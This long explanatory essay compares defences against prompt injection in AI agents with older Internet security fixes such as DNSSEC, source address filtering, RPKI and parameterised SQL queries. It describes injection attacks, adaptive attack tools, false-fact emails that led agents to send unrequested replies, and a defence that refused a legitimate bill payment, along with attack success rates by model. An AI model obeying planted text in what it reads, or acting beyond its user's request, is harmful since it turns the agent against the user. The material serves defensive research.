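| Only the user's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |

Letting the request determine which sources count doubled the number of completed tasks compared with accepting only the request itself, and barely reduced security. This result depends on a good router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, but with Gemini 3 Flash, which loosened many more of the default rules, attack success rose to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any rule reduced it to zero, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks.

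ROPE also held up against AutoDojo, the automated attack that raised success rates against the PIGuard detector. On Qwen3-235B, the same attack raised the success rate from 7.1% to 28.5% against DRIFT, a rival defence in which a language model judges whether the agent's actions fit the user's intent. Rewording an injection can change the model's judgement of intent, but it can't change where an account number came from.

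Across two benchmarks and all the models tested, 51 fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the agent recommended a hotel that the injection had promoted but made no harmful tool call. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate destination, such as a phishing link in a message to the colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be set entirely by text that an attacker could write.

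ROPE assumes that origin labels are truthful, which is hard to guarantee for email. DMARC verifies only Lily's domain, so the label on her message is reliable only if her provider stops its other customers from sending as her. If her domain has an overly permissive SPF record, a stranger may also be able to pass as her. If she writes through a mailing list, the list's address may replace hers. An attacker who has broken into her account passes every check.

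Replay could also become more serious than the nuisance of a repeated advertisement, because an agent might pay a genuine payment request again if someone resends it. DKIM2's 14-day limit and signed recipients would make replay harder.

Origin rules can also block legitimate work. One user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it as the bill instructed. The payee's account number appeared only on the bill, which ROPE treats as text that anyone might have written. ROPE therefore refused the payment, although there was no attack. Of 411 test runs without an attack, 96 failed after ROPE refused a call, and in 83 of those the correct value appeared only in untrusted content. Ma and colleagues suggest that verified signatures on content could make more sources acceptable. The electricity company would then have to sign its bills, and it has little reason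 to start until many agents check for signatures.

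## Signatures and address checks that depend on others

For decades, much of the benefit of three Internet repairs has depended on work done by someone else. DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records, source address filtering stops forged packets near their sender, and RPKI lets networks check who may announce a block of addresses.

### From the root key to one name

DNS is divided into zones, each run by one operator. With DNSSEC, a zone's operator signs its records, and the zone above publishes a fingerprint of the signing key. To check the address of www.bank.example, a validating resolver works downwards:

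1. The resolver starts with a copy of the root zone's public key, which usually came with its software. It fetches the root's current list of keys and verifies the signature on the list.
2. The root zone holds a signed DS record, which contains a hash of a key belonging to .example. The resolver fetches the keys of .example and checks that one of them matches the hash and has signed the list.
3. The .example zone holds a DS record for bank.example, and the resolver repeats the check.
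4. The resolver uses a key from bank.example to verify the signature on the address itself.

What happens when a link is missing depends on whether the parent zone says it should be there.

| What the resolver finds | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Every signature is valid | The address, marked as authenticated |
| The parent zone proves, with a signature, that it has no DS record for the domain | The address, unchecked, as in ordinary DNS |
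| A DS record exists, but a signature below it is missing, expired or wrong | An error called SERVFAIL, and no address |

The signed proof in the second row stops an attacker from removing a domain's signatures and claiming it never had any.

Resolvers also return SERVFAIL for ordinary server trouble, so the user can't tell an attack from a breakdown. *Rolling the root key* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific Internet address registry APNIC, describes the error as an implicit invitation to try another resolver. If the user's device has a second resolver that doesn't validate, the device may accept the forged address from that one.

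### How many people it protects

DNSSEC validation has spread much further than signing. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that validation reached 36% in 2025, while only 7% of domains had a signed delegation, meaning a DS record in the parent zone. Validation is well above that level in some regions. CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover* gives rates of 53% for Africa and nearly 98% for Ghana, based on figures from ICANN, which coordinates the root zone.

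DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the resolver validates signatures and the name is signed. In APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), chief scientist Geoff Huston combined measurements of these two conditions. About a third of users had validating resolvers, and 3.2% of queries to a large public resolver were for signed names, so about 1% of lookups were protected (0.33 × 0.032). Signed names make up a smaller share of queries than of domains because the most popular names are mostly unsigned.

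Huston's *Some DNSSEC Measurements* lists providers that have validated for over a decade, others that have just started, and some that have switched validation off. The validation rate had fallen to about 10% in Portugal and 9% in Romania. When a domain owner makes a DNSSEC mistake, a validating provider's customers lose access to the site and probably blame the provider, while customers of providers that don't validate can still reach it.

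### The price of a signature

Such mistakes are the most familiar problem with DNSSEC. Signatures expire, and if a domain's owner forgets to renew them, the domain goes offline for everyone behind a validating resolver. In September 2021 the messaging company Slack turned on DNSSEC for slack.com, found a fault in its signed answers, and withdrew the DS record. Resolvers that had stored the record kept requiring signatures until their copies expired, which took up to a day. Slack no longer supplied those signatures, so some users could not connect.

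Replies also get larger. APNIC advises keeping them below 1,210 bytes, since networks may split bigger packets and lose the pieces. A resolver that can't get an answer in one packet has to ask again over TCP, which takes longer.

The most serious flaw came from an effort to prevent outages. A zone can have several keys at once, such as when its owner is replacing one. Each signature identifies its key by a 16-bit tag, but two keys can have the same tag. The standard therefore called for resolvers to try every matching key, and later advice was to try every signature too, so that one bad key would not make a domain unreachable.

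Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, turned this into an attack called KeyTrap. The attacker sets up a domain with many invalid signatures and many keys that share a tag, then gets a resolver to look it up. With *k* keys and *s* signatures, the resolver makes *k* × *s* checks before the lookup fails. One reply could cause more than 500,000 checks. On the Unbound resolver, an ordinary signed lookup took about 811,500 processor instructions and the attack took 1.7 trillion, about two million times as many. Depending on the software, a single packet stalled a resolver for 170 seconds to 16 hours.

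The instruction to try all keys dated from 1999, and every validating resolver the researchers tested was vulnerable. They reported the flaw in November 2023 and helped vendors develop patches. A patched resolver no longer loses other users' queries, but an attacker can still put it under heavy load. Heftrig and colleagues blame the flaw on the principle of being liberal in what one accepts. That principle is hard to give up in a retrofit because domains need to keep working when their operators make mistakes.

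DNSSEC did not always keep forged answers out either. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang, Bertino and colleagues, 2026) modelled ten of its standards formally and found that the core guarantees held, but that there was a gap in the standards for wildcards, which are records that answer for any name under a domain. A signature states how many parts the original name had, and the resolver uses that number to reconstruct the wildcard. The standards did not require the resolver to check that the result lay inside the signer's own zone. Under certain conditions, the owner of one domain could therefore make a resolver give out false addresses for some neighbouring domains and mark them as authenticated. All four vendors whose resolvers accepted these wildcards have released fixes.

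### Has DNSSEC failed?

Huston argues that DNSSEC has failed, at least in its present form, and that economics explains this better than technical faults do. Operators of resolvers and name servers bear the costs and get little in return. An application usually can't tell whether anyone validated the address it received, so it has to authenticate the server some other way, as HTTPS already does on the web. If a site has a certificate, signing its DNS records adds little that the owner can see. For the owner of a heavily used name, signing slightly reduces the risk of attack but adds a real risk of taking the site down by accident. When Huston wrote, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple had all left their main content-hosting names unsigned.

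In the comments on Huston's article, one reader pointed out that some European countries have signed most of their domains and that most of their users have validating resolvers, without much trouble. Another objected that DNS also holds data other than addresses, such as the SPF records that mail servers check and the tokens that prove control of a domain to a certificate authority, one of the companies that issue HTTPS certificates. A third agreed with Huston, saying that criminals do well without forging DNS, so DNSSEC defends against something few of them do.

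The point about certificates has since become stronger. Someone who forges the DNS answers that a certificate authority receives may obtain a valid certificate for another person's domain. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) requires certificate authorities to validate DNSSEC, where a domain uses it, from 15 March 2026. No member of the forum, which consists of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted against the rule. A domain owner who signs their records now gets some protection even if no visitor's resolver validates, because a few dozen companies check the signatures. The forum noted, however, that few domains with certificates use DNSSEC, so most lookups will be unaffected.

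Automation makes signing easier. In several country domains, including Switzerland's .ch and Sweden's .se, an owner's DNS software can publish a new key signed with the old one, and the parent zone updates the DS record without anyone filling in a form. Under new guidelines, parent zones should reject an update that would break validation, and should let resolvers store a changed DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes at first. That time limit would have shortened Slack's outage considerably. But .com, with 159.4 million domains, can't use this automation until ICANN approves it.

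### Changing the root key

The root key is the hardest to replace because no zone above it can authenticate a new one. Instead, the old key signs the new key. A resolver that sees the new key, correctly signed, for 30 days adds it to the keys it trusts. Any resolver that misses the change will reject every signed domain, and unsigned ones too, because it can no longer verify the root's proof that they are unsigned.

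ICANN put off the first change of the DNS root key from 2017 to 2018 because confusing signals from resolvers suggested that some did not have the new key. The second change took place on 11 October 2026. Measurements beforehand differed widely. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reported that over 95% of the resolvers that send such signals had the new key. APNIC's test in April, which counted users instead of resolvers, found the new key for under 20% of users with validating resolvers. APNIC doubted its result because the test relied on SERVFAIL errors, which devices handle inconsistently.

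The change went ahead without a large outage. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had finished the change as planned and was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, the registry for Japan's .jp domains. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes a mail administrator whose older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, and an ASUS router that had only the old key. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

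DNSSEC therefore works, and its operators can maintain it at global scale. Huston's complaint that most domain owners have no strong reason to use it is still valid, although the rule for certificate authorities gives them a better reason than they had before.

### Filtering forged addresses

DNSSEC's larger replies also help attackers who want to flood a victim with traffic. The attacker sends small DNS queries with the victim's address as the source, so the name servers send their much larger replies to the victim. If a 60-byte query produces a 3,000-byte reply, the victim receives fifty times as much traffic as the attacker sends.

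The attack would fail if the attacker's own provider discarded packets with false source addresses. Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie recommended this in 2000 in a document known as BCP 38. A provider knows which addresses it has given each customer, so its router can drop any packet from that customer with a different source address. The check has to happen near the sender because a router in the middle of the Internet handles packets from thousands of networks and usually can't determine which source addresses are plausible.

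A provider that filters must configure the filter and risks dropping legitimate packets. For instance, a business with two providers may send packets through one using an address it got from the other. The filter protects victims on other networks, but the provider's own customers can still receive forged packets from any network that doesn't filter. If half of all providers filtered, an attacker could still send forged packets through the other half.

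The Spoofer project, which began in 2005, measures how many networks filter out packets with forged source addresses. Volunteers install a program that sends such packets to the project's servers, which record the ones that arrive. In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (2019), Luckie, Beverly and colleagues reported that at least a quarter of the tested networks let forged packets out. The researchers contacted operators and confirmed repairs in 352 blocks of 256 addresses each, but about ten times as many blocks still let forged packets out. The volunteers are not a random sample, so the rate for the whole Internet could be higher or lower.

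The project also found that at least two thirds of the networks it tested accepted packets from outside with forged internal source addresses. Blocking these packets protects the network that does the blocking, so incentives do not fully explain the failure to block them. Many operators may not know that their routers let these packets through.

### Who may announce a route

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach. Each announcement contains a block of addresses and a list of the networks on the path to it. In the original design, a network cannot verify either part. Routers prefer the announcement with the smallest matching block, so an attacker can draw traffic to itself by announcing part of someone else's block.

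In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing 256 of YouTube's addresses. Its provider passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. YouTube had announced the same addresses only as part of a block of 1,024, so routers elsewhere chose the smaller block, and much of the world could not reach YouTube for about two hours. Taking over addresses this way, by mistake or on purpose, is called a BGP hijack.

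The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce it and how small the announced pieces may be. Other networks download these statements and compare them with the routes they receive. A route that matches is valid, and a network can reject a conflicting route as invalid. If no statement covers the addresses, the result is "not found" and the network accepts the route as before. If YouTube had signed a suitable statement, Pakistan Telecom's route would have been invalid both because it came from the wrong network and because the block was too small.

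In May 2024, signed RPKI statements covered more than half of IPv4 routes for the first time, according to the US standards agency NIST. RPKI has fared better than DNSSEC or BCP 38 partly because a large carrier that rejects invalid routes also protects the smaller networks that buy connections from it. A few large carriers can therefore provide much of the protection, provided that address holders have signed their statements.

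The origin check does not verify the rest of the path. An attacker can announce a route that falsely ends with the legitimate network's number, as if the attacker were its neighbour. In August 2022 thieves used this trick to take over 256 of Amazon's addresses and stole about $235,000 in cryptocurrency from users of a trading service. Amazon's signed statement allowed blocks that small, so the forged route passed the origin check.

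In a scheme called BGPsec, each network signs the path before passing it on, so nobody can add or remove a network unnoticed. The standard was published in 2017, but operators have hardly used it. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, had already studied what path signatures would achieve while only some networks used them. They simulated attacks on a map of the Internet and used a survey of 100 operators to learn how much weight operators would give a signed path. Operators choose routes mostly by cost and then by length, and the most common answer was that security would come after both.

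With that ranking, path signatures added only a little to the protection that origin checks already provided. Suppose a network has a fully signed route to a bank through its provider, which charges it for traffic. An attacker's forged, unsigned route then arrives through one of the network's customers, which pays the network for traffic. The network switches to the forged route because it is cheaper, and loses the protection even though every network on the signed route had adopted path signatures. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack. The network could avoid it by always preferring signed routes, but few operators were willing to do that. If only some did, the inconsistent preferences could also make routing unstable.

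### Labels for agents

Website owners could help agents in a similar way by labelling which parts of a page they wrote and which came from visitors or advertisers, or by signing the parts they vouch for. Search engines already use something similar. In 2005 Google and its rivals introduced "nofollow", a label for links that search engines should give no credit, and in 2019 Google added one for links in user-generated content. Blogging software applied nofollow to comments automatically, so most site owners didn't have to do anything. Spammers kept posting comments anyway. Content Credentials, which are signed records of who made or edited a picture, are a second model, although they record a file's history and not what an agent may do because of it.

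The site's developers would have to do the labelling, which means tracking where every piece of text came from, including reviews, product descriptions from suppliers and advertisements loaded from other companies. A single wrong label could give a stranger's text the site's authority. Most of the benefit would go to the agent's user and the company that runs the agent. The same split between who does the work and who benefits has held back BCP 38.

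Some sites would gain directly from signing, however. A shop wants agents to complete purchases, and an electricity company wants them to pay bills like the one that ROPE blocked. If the major agents accepted payment details only from signed text, each of these companies would benefit as soon as it signed its own. A discussion forum has nothing comparable to gain, and its pages are full of strangers' text.

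A label also can't show that its author is honest. A criminal's website can accurately label every word as its own, just as a spammer's domain can pass DMARC. An agent would still need a reason to trust the site, for example, that the user named it.

Most pages that agents read will be unlabelled for years, and perhaps always, so agents can't refuse to read them. They could treat these pages as ROPE does, as information but never as the source of a payee or another sensitive value. By contrast, a DNSSEC resolver passes on the addresses of unsigned domains for any use, so it needs signed proof that a domain is unsigned. An agent that gives unlabelled text the least authority doesn't need such proof, because an attacker who strips a label only reduces the text's authority.

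This works only if the labels mark what the site vouches for. If they marked strangers' text instead, and everything else were trusted by default, an attacker could get text trusted by removing its label or by writing a review that breaks out of its marked area. Every old page without labels would also be trusted.

The routing study also suggests that agents should not rank price above signatures. An agent told to find the cheapest flight might have a signed offer from an airline and a lower, unsigned one on a page an attacker wrote. If it ranks price first, it will choose the attacker's page, just as the network in the example chose the cheaper route. The agent can use the unsigned price for comparison, but before paying, it should require a signed offer or ask the user.

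## Separating instructions from data

A label can record where a piece of text came from, but the text still enters the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. Telephone engineers and database programmers dealt with a similar mixing of commands and data by sending commands through a separate channel that outsiders could not write to.

### Commands sent as sound

In the 1960s, American long-distance lines carried conversations and the exchanges' control signals as sound on the same wires, an arrangement called in-band signalling. A steady 2600 Hz tone meant that a line was free. If a caller dialled a toll-free number and then played 2600 Hz into the mouthpiece, the exchange at the far end would react as if the caller had hung up. When the tone stopped, that exchange waited for the digits of a new call, which the caller supplied with more tones. The billing equipment at the near end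 still recorded a free call. John Draper became famous for producing the 2600 Hz tone with a plastic whistle from a cereal box.

According to *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* on Schneier on Security, AT&T could not stop callers from committing fraud with whistles that imitated its control tones while commands and voices shared a channel, even if it changed the tones, complicated them or tried to keep them secret. Signalling System 7 (SS7), which became a standard in the 1980s, sends the exchanges' commands over a separate data network. Callers can't reach that network by making sounds, so the whistles stopped working.

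SS7's designers expected only a small number of established telephone companies to connect, so exchanges accepted one another's commands without authentication. Deregulation and mobile roaming later brought in many more companies, and some let outsiders use their access. Attackers have used SS7 commands to locate phones and redirect text messages. In 2017 thieves in Germany intercepted the codes that banks had texted to customers and used them to empty the customers' accounts. Moving commands to a separate channel had stopped callers from issuing them, but any company on the network could still send commands it had no right to give.

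### Commands sent as text

A database that uses the language SQL receives its commands as text. A careless program builds that text partly from what a visitor typed, as in the upper line here. The lower line is a parameterised query:

`db.run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")`

`db.run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", name)`

Suppose a visitor enters the name `x' OR '1'='1`. In the upper version, the quotation mark after the x ends the name, and the rest becomes part of the command. The database then looks for orders where the customer is x or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every customer's orders. In the parameterised version, the database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the name, so it looks for orders from a customer literally called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

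The repair is complete because the database never needs to interpret the name. It only has to compare it with other names.

### Why a model has only one channel

The security specialist Bruce Schneier, who drew the comparison with the telephone network, doubts that today's models can have an equivalent of SS7, because he thinks much of their usefulness comes from the way data influences their behaviour. He still expects that a researcher will someday find a way to separate data from commands.

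In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many web security professionals mistake prompt injection for SQL injection and so expect a complete fix. In a database, an instruction is something the engine does and data is something it stores or looks up, so programmers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so he thinks developers will probably never fully solve prompt injection the way they solved SQL injection.

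He prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks developers can only make a model's confusion rarer and less harmful, whereas a programmer could remove the flaw in the compiler from Norm Hardy's story. He advises developers to rely on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears a repeat of the 2000s, when websites adopted SQL databases faster than they protected them. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after years of data leaks, and are now rare.

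His argument doesn't determine how often a well-trained model will mistake data for instructions, which researchers have to measure.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove something stronger. A model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding, and does all its further work on vectors. The word "delete" gets the same embedding in the developer's system text and in a stranger's email. Suppose someone had to judge from a vector alone whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate would be

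*P* = ½(1 − *TV*)

*TV* is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 if their distributions don't overlap. If *TV* were 0.98, even the best possible judge would be wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared process can guarantee perfect protection.

The overlap is certain for the embeddings of single words. Deeper in the model, each vector also reflects the surrounding text, and there the proof assumes an overlap that training might make very small. The guarantee is also narrow. It requires only that two untrusted texts with the same meaning always have the same effect on decisions such as tool calls, however an attacker encodes them. A model could meet this requirement and still follow a plainly worded request in untrusted text. The theorem also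 doesn't cover some designs, including those that process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts of the model and those that leave decisions about tool calls to outside software.

### Training a model to respect the boundary

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the parts of the context window by authority, with system text at the top and tool output at the bottom. The markers for these parts already existed, so the researchers changed the training data. They fine-tuned a model on conversations in which lower-ranked text contradicted higher-ranked text. The target answer was the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction.

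StruQ, also from 2024, is short for "structured queries", a reference to the database repair. The developer reserves special tokens to mark the instruction and the data, and ordinary software removes any copies of those tokens from the data. The developer then trains the model on examples with injections in the data. SecAlign uses similar examples but also shows the model the answer it should avoid. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) class both methods as adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by training on them.

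Let *x* be an input with an injection in it, *y*⁺ the answer to the user's request and *y*⁻ the answer to the injected one. StruQ adjusts the model's probabilities *π* to minimise

−log *π*(*y*⁺ | *x*)

SecAlign uses a method called direct preference optimisation, which compares the model with a copy *π*₀ from before the training and minimises

−log *σ*( *β* [ log (*π*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log (*π*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)) ] )

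Here *σ* is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may depart from the copy. StruQ only makes the right answer more likely, while SecAlign widens the gap between the right answer and the hijacked one.

Both did well against fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* defeated StruQ and Meta's version of SecAlign almost every time. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer and tool output) and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal vectors. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only what the markers changed.

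The researchers then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's words. The style of the text had the same internal effect as the marker, and when the two conflicted, style had the stronger effect. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it measured the most.

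If Ye and colleagues are right, a model trained on markers may have learned mostly to recognise familiar attacks, which would explain why new wording defeats it so easily. The correlation doesn't prove that confusion about roles causes every successful injection. A model could correctly identify an email as a stranger's and still follow the instructions in it.

### Marking the tokens themselves

Other researchers have changed the model's architecture so that each token's embedding depends on its role. A design called ISE adds a learned vector for the token's role to its embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). "Delete" in an email then has a different embedding from "delete" in the user's request. The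 rotation is fixed and adds no learned parameters, so a developer can apply it to an existing model and fine-tune the model to use it.

The application marks which tokens are data, such as everything in a retrieved email. An attacker can't forge this mark by writing text in the email, because the mark isn't text.

Zverev and colleagues compared the two designs with ordinary models that had special delimiter tokens and a prompt explaining them. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters (their adjustable numbers), and the researchers trained them all on the same general examples, which included no attacks. One test placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part and checked whether the model obeyed it only when it was in the instruction part. Rotation raised the score on this test by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model.

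Attack success fell by less, from an average of 14.7% of test cases to 4.9% on the emails and tables in BIPIA. On a harder set of injections that StruQ's developers designed, it fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%. ISE made almost no difference to attack success on either set. All the tests used fixed attacks and a single exchange, so they are weak evidence about agents that face a persistent attacker.

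Rotated embeddings also give a weaker guarantee than parameterised queries. A database that receives the visitor's text as a parameter cannot run it as a command. A model with rotated embeddings has a more reliable signal of which text is data, but it must still learn from examples how to use that signal, and the data can still influence every later token.

### How far trained resistance has come

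AI companies now train their models to resist injections and publish some of the results. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. In November 2025 it reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 working as a browser agent, with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment.

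That figure includes classifiers that scan incoming text and adjust the model's behaviour when they find an attack. Without them, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, against 13.8% on Sonnet 4.5, a smaller Claude model. Adding the safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 lowered its rate to 1.9%, a bigger difference than the one between the two models. Anthropic wrote that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

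On a harder test by the security firm Gray Swan, the same model did much worse. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The lower actual figures suggest that the model resists attacks in some situations however often the attacker tries, and fails after a few attempts in others.

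The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Anthropic published results for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, summarised by VentureBeat, in which all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

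By July 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5. Its system card, the document that describes a model's tests, reports that the largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the model's results on a common benchmark. An attack counts as successful in these results if at least one of the allowed attempts works.

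| Model | Developer | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | not given | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | not given | 43.9% |

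*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, in The Decoder, reported that attackers also failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. Anthropic had measured a success rate of 31.5% per attempt for Opus 4.8 without safeguards in 129 browser environments. The new result applies to Anthropic's own software, so some of the improvement may come from safeguards around the model. It is also compatible with a low risk of attack. If 2% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them about 7% of the time.

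OpenAI and Google have disclosed less about their own tests. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4, and Google's document for Gemini 3 lists measures against prompt injection but no success rate. OpenAI's score covers known attacks on one type of connection, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's rates against an attacker that adapts. The shared benchmark is more useful for comparing companies, though Anthropic published those results. Anthropic has since released newer models than Opus 5 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

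Commenting on the July results, Schneier said that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but that developers are "getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". A reader objected that the paper Schneier linked as proof was about users jailbreaking a model, and that other architectures might behave differently.

### When more attacks made a weaker defence

Adversarial training needs attacks, and developers increasingly generate them with another model. In November 2026, news coverage of the PIPETTE study, by He and colleagues, reported that training on more attacks could leave agents easier to hijack. The study used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. Each model was trained on the successful attacks from one tool and then tested with three kinds of attack that were not in its training.

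They trained each model in two ways. In supervised training, the model copies the actions it took on the same task without an injection. In reinforcement learning, it tries the task and gets a reward of 1 only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The table gives the share of 40 test tasks on which the most effective of the three test attacks succeeded.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
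|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith supplied more attacks for both models (7,132 against 4,282 for Qwen and 1,783 against 1,671 for Llama), yet its attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. However, with 40 tasks, each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Only the top row shows a large difference (19 hijacked tasks against 11), and the other rows differ by one or two tasks.

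The experiment also compared two tools rather than a smaller and a larger sample from the same tool, so it doesn't show that adding attacks to a training set makes an agent worse. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks worked on the untrained Qwen model, so the agents were no easier to hijack than they would have been without training.

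The proposed explanation is that an attack tool that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, earns its reward by repeating that trick in new words. He et al. had a language model describe how each successful injection worked and sorted the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary accounted for a separate family of attacks. With RL-Hammer's attacks, the score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. With PISmith's attacks, it stagnated or declined after an early stage.

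Their own attack tool receives an extra reward of 1 minus this score when an attack works, so the reward is largest for a strategy missing from the dictionary. Its scores on the separate attacks reached about 0.60 and 0.77. After three models were trained on its output with a more detailed form of feedback, attackers who could revise their wording about 250 times succeeded against them in at most 10% of the 40 tasks.

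Training can also make an agent less useful. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama model completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%, so its low attack success rate may be partly due to giving up early. The Qwen model trained with the new method completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.9% before training.

### Planted text that gives no orders

All these methods assume that an injection is an instruction in a place where only data should be. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for attacks that state a false fact. For example, an email may ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The request is ordinary, and the agent should act on it only if the approval is real.

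Researchers built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one pair, a contracts department reports that an agreement is ready for signature. One version adds that the recipient's assistant "has been pre-authorized to send acknowledgment emails", and the other says that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains typical injection phrases.

Two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 AUROC at telling the versions apart. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random email with the false claim as more suspicious than a random one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The detectors received only the emails, and nothing in an email's text shows whether the recipient really gave permission, so a much better detector with the same input would face the same difficulty.

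The researchers then gave the emails to an agent that could send replies. Some users had asked only for a summary, so the agent should have sent nothing. Others had asked it to reply. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| Model | Summary requested, neutral email | Summary requested, false claim | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
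| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| The same model with SecAlign training | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign training made the agent much more likely to send emails that nobody had asked for. It also made the agent less likely to report attacks, possibly because a model that learns to ignore injected text also learns not to mention it. On 4,300 injections from the *LLMail-Inject* contest, the SecAlign model flagged 54.6% for the user, compared with 89.8% for the original model. Neither model sent an email in response to these injections.

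The false claim added only three or four percentage points. Most of the unwanted emails came from the agent being too ready to reply to anything. Its system text encouraged this with an instruction to send email directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. The result is therefore a warning about how SecAlign training can interact with a developer's instructions, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the false claim is.

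Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may be shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same criteria to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by giving the agent false information about one of these criteria, such as a forged permission, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

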